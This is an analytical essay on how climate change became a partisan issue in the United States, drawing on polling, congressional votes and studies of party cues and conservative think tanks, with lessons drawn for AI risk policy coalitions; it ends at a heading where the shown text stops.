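# How climate change became a partisan issue in the United States, and what it warns AI risk coalitions about

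## How climate policy in the United States divided by party

Climate change is one of the issues on which Democrats and Republicans in the United States disagree most. In March 2026, the Pew Research Center surveyed 3,524 American adults (Kennedy and Pula 2026, *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change*). It found that 75% of Democrats and 21% of Republicans attribute warming mostly to human activity, and that 87% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans think the federal government does too little about climate change.

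The parties used to be much closer on environmental issues. Large majorities of both parties in Congress passed the main air pollution laws of 1970 and 1990. As late as September 1997, strong Democrats and strong Republicans gave pollsters almost the same answers about whether the world was warming. The division opened over about twenty years, and it grew much faster in Congress than among voters. By July 2010, when an effort to limit greenhouse gas emissions failed in the Senate, no Republican senator would support it.

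### Sorting, polarization and the party gap

The *party gap* is the share of Democrats who give a particular answer in a poll minus the share of Republicans who do. In Pew's 2026 polling, the party gap on human causes of warming is 54 points (75% of Democrats minus 21% of Republicans). *Polarization* is the distance between the parties' positions on an issue, and it can be wide among politicians while still narrow among voters. *Partisan sorting* is the process by which people's views on an issue come to line up with their party.

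Sorting can go a long way while average opinion stays where it was. Take an invented country of 100 Democrats and 100 Republicans, and ask all of them in two different years whether the government should limit emissions:

| | Earlier year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats who say yes | 62 of 100 | 85 of 100 |
| Republicans who say yes | 58 of 100 | 35 of 100 |
| Everyone who says yes | 120 of 200 (60%) | 120 of 200 (60%) |
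| Party gap | 4 points | 50 points |

Someone who saw only the national figure would conclude that nothing had happened. The table also doesn't show whether people changed their views or their parties. The same numbers could appear if 23 Democrats came to support limits on emissions while 23 Republicans turned against them, or if 23 Democrats who opposed limits became Republicans and 23 Republicans who favored them became Democrats. Both count as sorting, and a pollster who interviews a fresh sample each year cannot tell which happened.

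Americans have become more divided by party over the cause of warming. In 2001, when the polling company Gallup first asked whether warming came more from human pollution or from natural changes, 72% of Democrats, 59% of independents and 52% of Republicans chose pollution. In March 2026, according to Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.*, the figures were 90%, 65% and 28%. The gap between Democrats and Republicans grew from 20 points to 62. The national figure is now 64%, and it was about 61% in 2001 if the three groups were about equal in size.

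Gallup's gap is wider than Pew's partly because the surveys differ. Gallup asks whether human pollution or natural changes cause warming. Pew also records people who see no solid evidence of warming or are not sure, and it counts independents who lean toward a party as members of that party. Gaps are therefore comparable only within one series. They also vary by subject. Kennedy and Pula found that 54% of Republicans support American participation in international climate efforts and 92% of Democrats do, a gap of 38 points. Republicans also differ by age, with 48% of those under 30 saying the government does too little, compared with 21% of those aged 50 and over.

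### Congress in the 1990s

The Senate passed the Clean Air Act amendments of 1970 unanimously, and only one member of the House opposed them. In *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change*, the political scientist Deborah Guber (2017) compares that vote with the one on the law's next major revision, in 1990, which 89 senators and 401 members of the House supported. Mitch McConnell, later the Republican leader in the Senate, voted for the 1990 revision. Jim Inhofe was one of its sponsors in the House, and 25 years later he threw a snowball on the Senate floor to cast doubt on global warming.

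President George H. W. Bush, a Republican, negotiated a version of *cap and trade* into the 1990 law. Under such a policy, the government limits total emissions and lets firms buy and sell permits to emit. The 1990 system covered sulfur dioxide, which causes acid rain. Advocates of climate legislation later borrowed the design for carbon dioxide, expecting that a market method once backed by a Republican president would win Republican votes.

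Guber warns that support for environmental protection in those years was wide but shallow. By the mid-1970s, researchers had already found that House Democrats voted for it more often than House Republicans, even after allowing for differences between their districts. Still, the gap was modest by later standards. The best long-term measure comes from the League of Conservation Voters, an environmental campaign group. Each year it picks important votes in Congress, decides which side of each is pro-environment, and scores every member from 0 to 100. In *Naming the Problem*, the political scientist Theda Skocpol (2013) averaged these scores by party. The difference between the parties was 24 points in 1970, 13.5 in 1980, 29 in 1990, 63.5 in 2000 and 73.5 in 2010.

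The Democratic average rose gradually, though members from coal and oil states often lagged. The Republican average fell faster, never again exceeding 30 after 1990 and soon staying mostly below 20. Part of the widening may come from a more divisive set of bills, because the League chooses which votes to score, and from the 1990s it chose more on climate and energy. The parties in Congress were also diverging on most other issues in those years. The period included two fights specific to climate, over an energy tax in 1993 and over the Kyoto Protocol, an international treaty to limit emissions.

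Voters divided much less than members of Congress. Skocpol compares the scores with a long-running survey question on whether the country spends too little on protecting the environment, and finds party gaps of only 10 to 15 points from the mid-1990s to 2006. AI Impacts' *Environmentalism in the United States Is Unusually Partisan* covers similar data over a longer period. In the later 1970s, Democrats were about 10 points more likely than Republicans to want more environmental spending. Republican support rose sharply in the 1980s, closing the gap, then fell steeply in the 1990s and 2000s. The gap between voters therefore began to reopen in the same decade as the one in Congress, and the timing is too close to tell from these data alone which came first.

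### The autumn of 1997

Two surveys show an early stage of voters' division by party over climate change. In October 1997 President Bill Clinton's administration began a campaign to build public support for the Kyoto treaty, which governments were to negotiate that December. For *The impact of the fall 1997 debate about global warming on American public opinion*, Krosnick, Holbrook and Visser (2000) surveyed 688 adults by telephone just before the campaign and another 725 just after it, using identical questions. They also counted television news stories on global warming, and found 12 in the three months before October and 224 in the three months after.

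The share of Americans who thought the world had probably been warming barely changed, from 77% before the campaign to 79% afterwards. But within months, the share who thought warming was happening rose from 73% to 87% among self-described strong Democrats and only from 68% to 69% among strong Republicans, widening the gap between them from 5 points to 18. The gap on whether temperatures would rise in the future grew from 9 points to 22.

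On the question about past warming, nearly all the change came from Democrats, who became more convinced, while on the question about future warming it came mostly from Republicans, whose figure fell from 66% to 55%.

Strong partisans were only part of each sample, so these percentages have wide margins of error, and the initial 5-point gap may be due to chance. The evidence that the gap widened is stronger, because it also widened on two policy questions, although the same people answered all four questions. Even then, 80% of strong Republicans wanted the government to limit air pollution from business. The parties began to separate in the autumn of 1997, but they were still much closer than they are today.

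The partisan gap grew most among people who said they knew little about global warming. *American Opinion on Global Warming*, a version of the study published in the magazine Resources, divided strong partisans by how much they said they knew. The gap on whether global warming was happening rose from 1 point to 20 among those who claimed little or no knowledge, and from 9 to 11 among those who claimed more.

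### The McCain-Lieberman votes and the peak of 2007

The Senate held its first vote on a bill to limit greenhouse gases on October 30, 2003. John McCain, a Republican from Arizona, and Joe Lieberman, a Democrat from Connecticut, sponsored the bill, which would have returned emissions to their 2000 level by 2010. They did not expect to win, and had said that more than 40 votes would count as a success, according to the American Institute of Physics bulletin *Senate Votes Against Mandatory Greenhouse Gas Emissions Controls* (2003). The bill failed 43 to 55. "You can only win by marshaling public opinion," McCain said afterwards, in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Casts Historic Vote on McCain-Lieberman Global Warming Bill* (2003).

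The two senators tried again in June 2005 and lost by 60 votes to 38. Six Republicans had voted yes in 2003, according to AIP's *Senate Roll Call Vote on Greenhouse Gases Control Amendment* (2003), and six did so in 2005, so the drop from 43 yes votes to 38 came from the Democratic side. Salon's *While world burns, Democrats say no to nukes* (2005) counted 11 Democrats against the second bill, four of whom had supported the first, and attributed their defection to subsidies for nuclear power. Nearly nine in ten of the Republican senators who voted were opposed each time.

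Meanwhile, public concern was rising. Al Gore, Clinton's former vice president, released the documentary *An Inconvenient Truth* in 2006, and early in 2007 the United Nations' climate science panel called global warming unequivocal. In Gallup polls, the share of Americans who worried "a great deal" about global warming rose from 26% in March 2004 to 36% in March 2006 and peaked at 41% in March 2007. Skocpol notes that Republicans' concern also rose for a while, from a lower level.

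Public concern about climate change peaked in mid-2007 and fell through 2008, according to a quarterly index that Skocpol cites and that sociologists built from many polls. Doubts about the science grew mainly among Republicans, in the period when Fox News began to present climate science as a hoax. The decline started before the recession and well before Barack Obama became president, which counts against the familiar explanations that blame one or the other.

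The share of Americans who tell Gallup they worry a great deal about climate change has since passed its 2007 peak, reaching 46% in 2020 and standing at 44% in March 2026. But that worry is now more concentrated among Democrats. An average of 69% of Democrats have worried a great deal since 2017, while the share of Republicans who do fell to 6% in 2026, the lowest Gallup has recorded for them.

### Whether 2008 was a bipartisan high point

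Accounts of the climate split often treat 2008 as the moment when agreement was within reach. People remember a television advertisement that Gore's climate organization paid for that spring. In it, Newt Gingrich, a Republican former Speaker of the House, sat on a couch beside Nancy Pelosi, the Democratic Speaker, and the two agreed that the country had to act on climate change. Gingrich later publicly regretted taking part. That year's presidential candidates, Obama and McCain, also agreed in principle, and PBS (2008) reported in June that both had called for a cap on carbon dioxide emissions.

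On June 6, 2008, senators voted on whether to end debate on a cap-and-trade bill from Lieberman and John Warner, a Virginia Republican. The motion needed 60 votes and got 48, with 36 against. Warner and six other Republicans voted for it. Four of those seven, including Warner, had voted against the McCain-Lieberman bill in 2003. The League of Conservation Voters put total support at 54 senators in its summary of the vote, *Global Warming*, because six absent senators had said they would have voted yes. Ten of the 54 had not supported climate legislation in the earlier votes.

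But a vote to end debate commits a senator to less than a vote to pass a law, and President George W. Bush had promised a veto anyway. Even so, more than 80% of the Republican senators who voted were opposed. Doubt about climate change was also already rising among Republican voters.

McCain's record looks worse than his campaign speeches. The League's scores put him near the center of the Senate in the years of his two bills with Lieberman. By 2007, when he was seeking the Republican presidential nomination, his score had dropped below those of the party's leaders in Congress, who were among the most consistent opponents of environmental bills. Skocpol reads this as a sharp turn to the right by someone environmental groups still counted as a friend. But the 2007 and 2008 scores partly reflect absences, because the League counts a missed vote as a vote against, and a senator running for president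 misses many. McCain was absent on June 6, 2008, and Lieberman placed a statement in the Congressional Record (2008) that McCain would have voted to end debate. Skocpol's stronger evidence is McCain's 2009 score, which was also below the leaders' although the campaign was over, and his choice of running mate in 2008. Sarah Palin, the governor of Alaska, doubted climate science and campaigned for more oil drilling.

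So the claim holds for what a few prominent politicians said in public and for a small rise in Republican votes in the Senate, but not for the parties as a whole. By 2008 the gap between the parties in congressional voting had been above 60 points for most of a decade. If "high point" means that both parties voted for a major environmental law, 1990 fits far better.

### The House vote of 2009 and the Senate collapse of 2010

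In June 2009, when Obama was president and Democrats controlled both chambers of Congress, the House passed a cap-and-trade bill by 219 votes to 212. The bill was called Waxman-Markey after its two Democratic authors. More than one in six House Democrats opposed it, so it would have failed by 211 to 220 if the eight Republicans who voted for it had voted against it.

| Vote | For | Against | Republicans for | Share of Republicans voting |
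|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate, October 2003 | 43 | 55 | 6 | 12% |
| Senate, June 2005 | 38 | 60 | 6 | 11% |
| Senate, June 2008 (to end debate) | 48 | 36 | 7 | 18% |
| House, June 2009 | 219 | 212 | 8 | 5% |

The Senate never voted on the bill. Under Senate rules, most bills need 60 senators to agree to proceed, and Democrats from states that depended on coal and oil were reluctant to support a cap. The bill's backers therefore needed some Republicans. Repeated attempts at compromise failed, and Harry Reid, the Democratic leader, gave up in July 2010. By then every Republican senator had refused to support any version. That included McCain, who was facing a primary challenger from the right.

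Primaries had become the main threat to Republicans who might have compromised. The Tea Party, a conservative protest movement that began in early 2009, campaigned against cap and trade and helped unseat several of them. Mike Castle of Delaware, who had supported cap and trade in the House, lost the party's Senate nomination in 2010 to a much less experienced candidate. Skocpol notes that nineteen of the twenty serious Republican challengers for Senate seats that year declared climate science inconclusive or wrong.

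Climate change therefore became partisan at different times for different groups. Members of Congress divided mostly in the 1990s, when the gap between the parties grew by 34.5 of the 44.5 points it would gain between 1990 and 2010. The shift among party activists is harder to date. Conservative think tanks and foundations were organizing against climate policy by the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, but local activists who could end a Republican's career over it became a visible force only in 2009. Ordinary voters divided last. On the Gallup questions that AI Impacts followed, the gap between the parties' voters grew from about 15 points in 1997 to more than 50 by 2021, which means much of it opened after Congress had split.

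People who work on AI risk, the possibility of severe harm from advanced AI, study this history because their issue has some of the same features. Experts warn of dangers that most people cannot yet observe, the proposed remedies often involve regulating a powerful industry, and a federal law will usually need votes from both parties. AI Impacts, a research group concerned with the future of AI, argues that the split over climate was avoidable. It points to a 2021 Pew survey of 17 advanced economies, in which the American divide was almost twice as wide as any other and seven countries had no significant divide, and infers that the choices of particular decision makers probably explain the difference. The comparison shows that climate change does not have to divide people politically, but it is weaker evidence that individuals' choices caused the American split. The United States also has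 a large fossil fuel industry, and Guber finds similar divisions in other rich countries with large reserves, especially Australia. People in AI policy can try to avoid the kind of choices that may have divided the parties on climate, but good choices by advocates may not be enough if the cause was industry interests or the general drift of American politics.

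## The view that signals from party leaders divided the public

Members of Congress divided over climate change before most voters did, and many political scientists think this is why voters divided too. On this view, most people noticed which politicians worried about climate change and which did not, and sided with the politicians they trusted rather than studying the climate themselves.

An *elite cue* is a signal from a politician or other party figure that shows voters where a party stands, such as a speech, a vote in Congress or an appearance in a television advertisement. An *in-group cue* comes from a voter's own party and tends to attract the voter, while an *out-group cue* comes from the opposing party and may repel them.

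It matters whether signals from people's own party leaders or from the other party's leaders did more to divide Americans. If Republican voters became skeptical of climate change because Republican politicians were, climate advocates needed more Republican politicians on their side. If Republican voters were reacting against Democrats such as Al Gore, some of the most famous advocates were driving away people they needed.

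### How a cue works

Most people know little about most political issues, and climate change is harder to understand than most. Guber's 2017 review gives examples. When Pew asked Americans in 1997 what the "greenhouse effect" was, 38% failed to pick "environmental danger" from a list that included a new advance in agriculture and a new architectural style. In another survey in 2000, 54% said a hole in the atmosphere caused the greenhouse effect. Ten years later, after Gore's film and a Nobel Peace Prize for climate work, 49% still thought the space program was partly to blame for climate change.

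One voter has almost no influence on climate policy, so people have little reason to spend hours learning more about the science. The economist Anthony Downs called this "rational ignorance". People rely on shortcuts instead. Some judge global warming by the weather outside, and in one experiment that Guber cites, the temperature of the room affected people's answers. On political questions, party is one of the most common and stable shortcuts.

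News coverage gives people the information they need to use this shortcut. An article about a climate bill normally names its sponsors and opponents. A reader who skips the details of emission permits can still learn that Democrats support the bill and Republicans oppose it.

Voters then move toward their own party's position, away from the other party's, or both. A single statement can lead a politician's supporters to adopt a belief and opponents to reject it, perhaps more firmly than before. Grist, an environmental news site, gives the example of Donald Trump joking during a cold spell that some global warming would be welcome.

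The best-known version of this theory comes from the political scientist John Zaller, whose 1992 book used the Vietnam War as an example. According to Guber's summary in *A Cooling Climate for Change?* (2013), the public responds to an issue in a fairly non-ideological way while leaders agree, and ideologically once leaders disagree along party lines. Leaders' signals affect only the people who receive them, so the theory predicts that Democrats and Republicans who follow politics will end up further apart than those who don't.

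### Whether attentive voters divided more

In a 2013 study, Guber tested this with Gallup surveys from 1990, 2000 and 2010. Each time, Gallup asked people how much they worried about six environmental problems, including global warming, air pollution and the loss of tropical rainforests. Guber added each person's answers into a score from 0 to 18 and compared people of similar age, education, income, race and gender. A liberal Democrat scored about 1 point higher than a conservative Republican in 1990, 2.1 points higher in 2000 and 4.5 points higher in 2010.

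By 2010 the partisan gap on global warming was also wider among people who said they understood the issue. Democrats who said they understood it worried far more than other Democrats, while Republicans who said so worried less than other Republicans. The share of Americans who said they did not understand global warming at all had fallen from 22% in 1992 to 3%, so many more people now belonged to the groups furthest apart. Guber concludes that people divided as they learned where the parties stood, and that nothing in the subject itself forces the parties to disagree.

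These people were rating their own understanding, though, and committed partisans may claim to understand an issue just because they feel strongly about it. Education is a less subjective measure, and it gives a similar result. Graphs by the political scientist Michael Tesler, published in the Monkey Cage's *You Want More Epistemic Closure?* (2011), show that well-educated liberals and conservatives were further apart on global warming than less educated ones.

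The surveys by Krosnick and colleagues from the autumn of 1997 are evidence against Zaller's theory, since the party gap grew most among people who said they knew little. Part of this result fits the theory, because people who claimed more knowledge were already further apart before the campaign began and may have picked up the parties' positions earlier. But by the end the gap was wider among those who claimed little knowledge, the reverse of what the theory predicts. The groups were small, so the difference may not mean much. A sudden burst of publicity may also work differently from years of ordinary news, since it reaches people who usually pay no attention and have no settled opinion.

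In *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, Tesler (2017) tried to separate the effect of cues from that of a general conservative distrust of science by comparing doubts about climate change with doubts about evolution. Scientists broadly agree on both, and American conservatives are more likely than liberals to doubt both, but politicians argue about climate change in the news much more than about evolution. If distrust of science alone explained their climate skepticism, conservatives who follow the news should be no more skeptical than those who don't. Tesler found that following the news was perhaps the strongest predictor of climate skepticism among conservatives but had no influence on their doubts about evolution.

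The comparison with evolution is imperfect because many people form their views on evolution through religion, often in childhood, and those views may be hard for any politician to shift. Tesler's evidence over time avoids this problem. In the 1990s, before the news media presented climate change as a partisan issue, conservatives who followed politics were more likely than liberals to believe scientists about global warming. Conservative values alone can't easily explain this, because conservatives held those values before they became skeptical.

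Tesler also compared countries and found that the United States was the only one where interest in politics significantly predicted both more skepticism among conservatives and more belief among liberals. This is consistent with the wide American divide in Pew's 2021 survey of advanced economies, and suggests that what Americans heard from their politicians was unusual.

### Cues and public opinion over time

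In *Shifting public opinion on climate change*, Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins (2012) compared possible influences on Americans' concern about climate change between 2002 and 2010. They found that cues from political elites and the state of the economy had the largest effects. Publishing scientific information for the public had a minimal effect, and extreme weather had none. The amount of media coverage also mattered, but it depended largely on politicians' actions and the economy.

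Two of the three researchers later extended the analysis to 2013, using 74 surveys. They measured elite cues partly by scoring press releases on climate change from members of Congress as for or against action. Elite cues and the economy again influenced concern, and scientific information again had no effect. This time, weather also had an influence. Because the weather finding changed with three more years of data, it is not very secure, and the researchers warned that they were probably expecting too much of a model with only 52 data points.

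Both analyses also concern the average level of worry rather than the gap between the parties. Guber found that worry about air and water pollution rose and fell together with worry about global warming between 1989 and 2010. Cues about climate change can hardly explain why people worried less about polluted rivers. A weak economy or a general change in political mood more naturally explains swings in worry about every environmental problem at once. Cues better explain why Democrats and Republicans moved apart.

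In *Party Cues in the News*, Merkley and Stecula (2020) studied Republicans directly. They argue that Republican voters became skeptical largely in reaction to Democrats.

Merkley and Stecula first had to measure skepticism over a long period, which was difficult because pollsters change their questions. They combined 172 poll questions into an index. When a pollster asks the same question twice, the change in the answers shows which way opinion moved, even if the question is not comparable with other pollsters' questions. An index of this kind combines many such changes into one trend. Theirs covers 1986 to 2014 by year and 2001 to 2014 by quarter.

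To measure cues, the researchers used a computer to code climate coverage in two newspapers, recording messages from Democrats and Republicans along with other possible causes of skepticism. They then tested whether coverage or skepticism changed first. If politicians were only responding to voters, skepticism should change before coverage does. If cues shape opinion, past coverage should help predict current skepticism, even after accounting for past skepticism.

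The analyses linked skepticism to cues from party leaders, especially Democrats. When Democratic cues in the coverage rose by 10 percentage points, Republican skepticism rose by about 0.3 standard deviations, or roughly a third of the index's typical distance from its average.

The effect is modest, and in some models its statistical significance was borderline. Two newspapers are also a narrow sample of what Republicans read and watched. They may still be a fair guide to which politicians were speaking about climate change, but they would miss much of what conservative broadcasters added.

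A harder problem is that Democrats talk most about climate change when a bill or treaty is at stake, which is also when industry groups advertise against the measure and Republican politicians attack it. If skepticism rises in the same months, its correlation with Democratic cues may reflect the combined effect of all these messages. Testing whether the cues or the skepticism changed first cannot settle this, because a third factor could drive both and affect newspaper coverage sooner.

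A Republican backlash also cannot account for all of the widening between the parties. In 1998, 46% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun, according to Guber's 2013 study. By 2008 the figures were 76% and 41%. Five-sixths of the widening came from Democrats, who were moving toward their own leaders' position. But Republicans moved more than Democrats between 2001 and 2026 on whether humans cause warming. An account that relies on only one kind of cue therefore misses much of the change.

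### Experiments on climate cues

Experiments can rule out hidden causes by randomly assigning people to read different versions of a text. Any difference between the groups' answers beyond chance must then come from the text.

Merkley and Stecula ran an experiment with 2,970 Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They assigned each person to one of six conditions. Among strong Republicans, a cue from Democrats raised climate skepticism by 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. The effect disappeared when people received a cue that the parties agreed.

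The second result may be more useful than the first. Republicans in that condition learned that both parties accepted climate change, and the Democrats' acceptance did not put them off. This suggests that advocates do not have to hide Democratic support, as long as Republicans can see that some of their own leaders agree.

The participants came from Mechanical Turk, whose users differ from the general population. However, McConnell (2022), in *'The Green New Deal' as partisan cue*, cites a project that repeated 27 experiments there and got results close to those from representative samples. The size of the effect is a greater concern, because an increase of 0.06 is small compared with the distance between the parties in most surveys.

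McConnell tested whether a policy's name can act as a cue even when nobody mentions a party. The Green New Deal, a 2019 proposal in Congress associated mainly with Democrats, combined climate measures with spending on jobs and social programs. In polling that McConnell cites, 81% of registered voters and 57% of conservative Republicans liked the idea when few people had heard of it. Within four months, most voters knew the name and Republican support had dropped sharply.

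In early 2021, McConnell surveyed 1,203 residents of rural counties in eleven western states. One group read about an unnamed policy that promised lower greenhouse gas emissions, millions of new jobs and spending on infrastructure. A second group read the same description with the name "the Green New Deal" attached. A third group also read that climate change would bring less water for farmers, more wildfire damage and more heat waves to the region. Everyone rated the policy from 1 (extremely opposed) to 7 (extremely supportive).

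| Average support | Democrats | Republicans | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy without the name | 6.2 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| With the name "the Green New Deal" | 6.0 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| With the name and the regional warning | 6.1 | 2.6 | 3.4 |

After adjusting for differences between the groups, McConnell found that the name lowered support by 0.64 points overall on a seven-point scale. McConnell reports this as 9.1 percentage points, which refers to the share of the scale, not the share of people who changed sides. The fall was largest among Republicans, at 0.93 points, and small enough among Democrats to be due to chance. The warning about local damage made no clear difference.

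In the table, Democrats and Republicans were 3.0 points apart on the policy without the name and 3.6 points apart with it, so the name accounts for only a sixth of the gap. The rest may reflect real differences over what government should do, but it may also reflect years of earlier cues. By 2021 most people could probably guess which party would propose a plan to cut greenhouse gases and create millions of jobs, even if they never saw the name. An experiment can measure only the effect of one more cue, so on an old issue it may understate the total effect of cues.

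Another weakness of the survey is that only 0.9% of the people McConnell's team tried to reach completed it. Random assignment still makes the comparison between groups fair, but rural westerners who answer surveys may not react the same way as those who ignore them.

An experiment on a climate law that had already passed gave a similar result. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 included $369 billion for climate measures. In a nationally representative sample of 1,760 people, some participants read a description of those measures that mentioned no party. Others read that President Biden had signed the law and that environmental groups, labor advocates and leading Democrats in Congress backed it. Republicans and independents who read this version supported the law less. Because it named Democrats alongside environmental and labor groups, the experiment can't show which of them lowered support.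 The drop among independents matters because a party that loses them along with the other side's voters has a hard time protecting a law from repeal. McConnell also found lower support among people attached to neither party.

### Cues from Republican leaders

The experiments above mostly tested Democratic cues, but there is also evidence that Republican leaders can move their own voters. Tesler's national survey experiment on cues from Congress suggests that Americans would be less skeptical about human-caused warming if more Republicans in Congress accepted it, but that growing agreement in Congress about evolution would make no such difference. McConnell also cites experiments in which people became more willing to accept the facts about climate change when Republican members of Congress spoke about its importance.

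In an experiment on immigration, Afrouzi and Arteaga played participants speeches for and against immigrants by Presidents Obama and Trump, and compared their effects with those of an actor reading the same words. The president's identity changed beliefs only when the message was unexpected and the listener belonged to his party. If the same holds for climate, a Republican who speaks up for climate policy should persuade Republican voters more than a Democrat would, because the statement is unexpected.

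Such statements were the most persuasive cues, but they became rare because they were also the most politically damaging to make. When Mitt Romney, who became the 2012 Republican presidential nominee, accepted the basic science at a public meeting in New Hampshire, critics called his position "untenable for a Republican", according to Guber's 2017 review.

Trump's presidency allows a test in the other direction, because he is a Republican leader who questions global warming and opposes measures against it. *Elite cues and public climate attitudes* (2025) uses his presidency to study skepticism among Republicans. *Emotional foundations of the public climate change divide*, which uses data collected over the course of the 2016 election, found that belief in climate change fell immediately after Trump won and that feelings toward the Republican Party became warmer. The timing supports the theory,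 but the paper describes the fall in belief as general. If belief also fell among Democrats, attraction to Trump's views is unlikely to be the reason, and an election brings many other changes at the same time.

### Partisans who move toward the other party

*Updating amidst Disagreement* (Fowler and Howell, 2023) seriously challenges the idea that voters react against the other party. Fowler and Howell found that partisans often take the opposing party's position into account and move toward it, but only when they know where their own party stands and are judging a policy by degree, such as how high the minimum wage should be, rather than answering yes or no.

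Hertz (2021), in *How Sensitive are Partisans to Out-Party Cues?*, repeated the minimum wage experiment with 1,210 Democrats and Republicans, working from an early version of the paper that reported it. Participants read that Nancy Pelosi and Mitch McConnell each supported a minimum wage, set at random, and then gave their own preferred figure. People raised their answer by 22 cents for every extra dollar that their own party's leader supported, and by the same amount for every extra dollar that the other party's leader supported. Republicans raised theirs by 29 cents for every extra dollar that Pelosi supported, while their response to McConnell was not statistically significant.

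The result did not clearly hold on other issues. Hertz tried the same design on national security spending and an infrastructure bill, and at first found no significant effect of either leader. Nearly a fifth of the answers on each issue were extreme, such as infrastructure bills of more than $6 trillion. With those removed, people moved toward both leaders on infrastructure, but only toward their own leader on national security. The later findings are less convincing because Hertz removed so many answers after seeing the first results.

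Part of the effect also has a simpler explanation. People's guesses can shift toward any number they see on the screen, whoever is said to support it. Someone with no firm idea of the right minimum wage may treat $15 as a hint about what is reasonable.

Even so, these findings are hard to reconcile with a strong version of the backlash theory, in which anything a Democrat supports becomes unacceptable to Republicans. They fit better with Merkley and Stecula's experiment, where the backlash disappeared once Republicans heard that the parties agreed. Fowler and Howell's participants also knew their own leader's position. A Democratic cue may repel Republicans most when it is the only cue they hear, because they then assume that their own party disagrees.

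Climate politics has seldom met Fowler and Howell's conditions. Voters mostly heard yes-or-no questions about whether warming was real and whether a bill should pass. A Republican seldom had an opening to argue that a carbon price should be $10 instead of $30. Hostility probably matters too. A related study is titled *Evidence can change partisan minds but less so in hostile contexts*, and the climate debate after 2009 was hostile.

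Several other experiments suggest that party cues are weaker than the theory's critics fear. *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues* (2023) tested 48 messages on 24 issues. Democrats and Republicans were just as open to arguments and evidence when their own party's leader, Biden or Trump, took the opposite position. *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy info* (2026) found that giving people information about a policy weakens the influence of party cues, but getting them to think harder does not. This is fairly good news for advocates, because explaining a policy is easier than getting people to think harder about it.

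Party cues also seem to have less influence when they appear in real news. Skytte (2025), in *The Effect of Real-news Party Cues*, took 70 published articles about policy proposals and made a second version of each without the party cues. Among 12,177 Americans, the cues had mostly modest effects on opinion. Earlier experiments often found larger effects, but they used short artificial texts that contained little besides the party cue. A real article gives readers other reasons to like or dislike a proposal.

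So no single article or speech is likely to have turned many Republicans against climate policy. The theory depends on thousands of small cues over twenty years, most of them pointing the same way. That is plausible, but no experiment has reproduced it, and the studies that cover decades cannot fully separate the effect of cues from the effects of other events. There is good evidence that cues helped to divide voters, but fairly weak evidence about how much of the division they caused.

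The evidence is weaker still on whether Gore and other Democrats made things worse. Guber finds it "tempting to suggest" that they emboldened the opposition, and the evidence supports little more than that. Gore's film raised attention to climate change, and Republicans' concern rose for a while too. If prominent Democrats had kept quiet, Republican voters might have heard fewer Democratic cues to reject, but Congress might also have ignored the issue.

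A larger gap in cue theory is that it starts with leaders who already disagree. It can explain how a division in Congress spread to the public, but not why Republican politicians who had voted for the Clean Air Act in 1990 turned against climate policy over the next two decades, before most of their voters had asked them to.

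## The view that organized money and conservative media drove the split

Cue theory doesn't explain why Republican politicians turned against climate policy before their voters did. Many sociologists attribute this to pressure from a *counter-movement*, the network of companies, foundations, think tanks and campaign groups that organized against climate policy. In their account, fossil fuel companies and conservative foundations paid think tanks to question climate science and to warn about the cost of limiting emissions. People from the think tanks made these arguments at congressional hearings and on television. Conservative viewers came to doubt climate change, and some of them voted in primaries against Republicans who supported climate action. Other Republican legislators noticed and stopped supporting it.

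Researchers have documented the early steps, such as think tank publications and testimony to Congress, better than the later effects on voters. Publications and witnesses are fairly easy to count, but showing that any of them changed a voter's mind is much harder.

### Companies and think tanks

By the mid-1980s, the industries that climate policy would affect had their own climate experts. In 1989, companies and trade associations founded the Global Climate Coalition to represent business in the debate, and it was very active before governments met in Kyoto in December 1997. *Environmental Countermovements* (Brulle and Aronczyk, 2019) lists the other members of the counter-movement: conservative think tanks, charitable foundations, advocacy and lobby groups, and public relations firms, along with blogs and media outlets that spread the message.

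These organizations had different motives. Oil and coal companies wanted to protect their profits. Many conservative think tanks opposed a binding emissions treaty on principle because it would mean more regulation and, as they saw it, less national sovereignty. Skocpol adds that the 1992 Earth Summit took place just after the Soviet Union broke up, when conservatives were losing the foreign threat they had long used against liberals.

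Think tanks were also useful to companies because a think tank's report was harder to dismiss as industry influence than an oil company's. In the 1980s, environmental groups had successfully defended federal environmental rules, partly by drawing attention to industry's influence on the Reagan administration. Skocpol cites a count of 141 books skeptical about environmental problems, published in English between 1972 and 2005. For 130 of them, conservative think tanks had sponsored the book or had ties to its author. The number of such books rose sharply in the 1990s, just as Republicans in Congress were abandoning environmental bills.

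Republicans already had practical reasons to listen to business. These books gave them a further justification for opposing climate policy by letting them say that the science was unsettled. Skocpol doesn't suggest that members of Congress read the books and changed their minds.

### What the think tanks published

The sociologists Aaron McCright and Riley Dunlap measured how quickly conservative think tanks took up global warming by searching the websites of 26 leading ones for documents on the subject written since 1990. When they finished in April 1998, they had found 278 documents on the sites of 14 think tanks and could obtain 224 of them (*Challenging Global Warming as a Social Problem*, 2000).

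Only 27 of the 224 documents were from 1990 through 1995, and a third of those came out in 1992, the year of the Earth Summit. The think tanks then produced 31 in 1996 and 166 in 1997, the year of the Kyoto conference. Most of the early documents were books, chapters or long policy studies, while 45% of those from 1996 and 1997 were press releases or newspaper opinion pieces, which are much quicker to write and read.

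McCright and Dunlap also sorted the documents by argument. They found that 71% called the evidence for global warming weak or wrong, 62% warned that climate policies would do more harm than good, usually to the economy, and 13% argued that warming would be beneficial. One Hoover Institution publication listed less snow shoveling and lower heating bills as benefits.

The method probably exaggerates the increase. Few organizations had websites in the early 1990s, and a think tank that set one up later would have been more likely to post an old book than an old press release. But this can hardly explain a fivefold rise between 1996 and 1997. The think tanks were responding to the prospect of a treaty.

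Organized opposition to climate action continued after Kyoto. In *Computer-assisted classification of contrarian claims about climate change* (2021), Coan, Boussalis and colleagues used a computer to classify about twenty years of material from conservative think tanks and skeptical blogs. They found that most of it attacked climate science and scientists, and that a growing share targeted climate policy.

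### Hearings and newspapers

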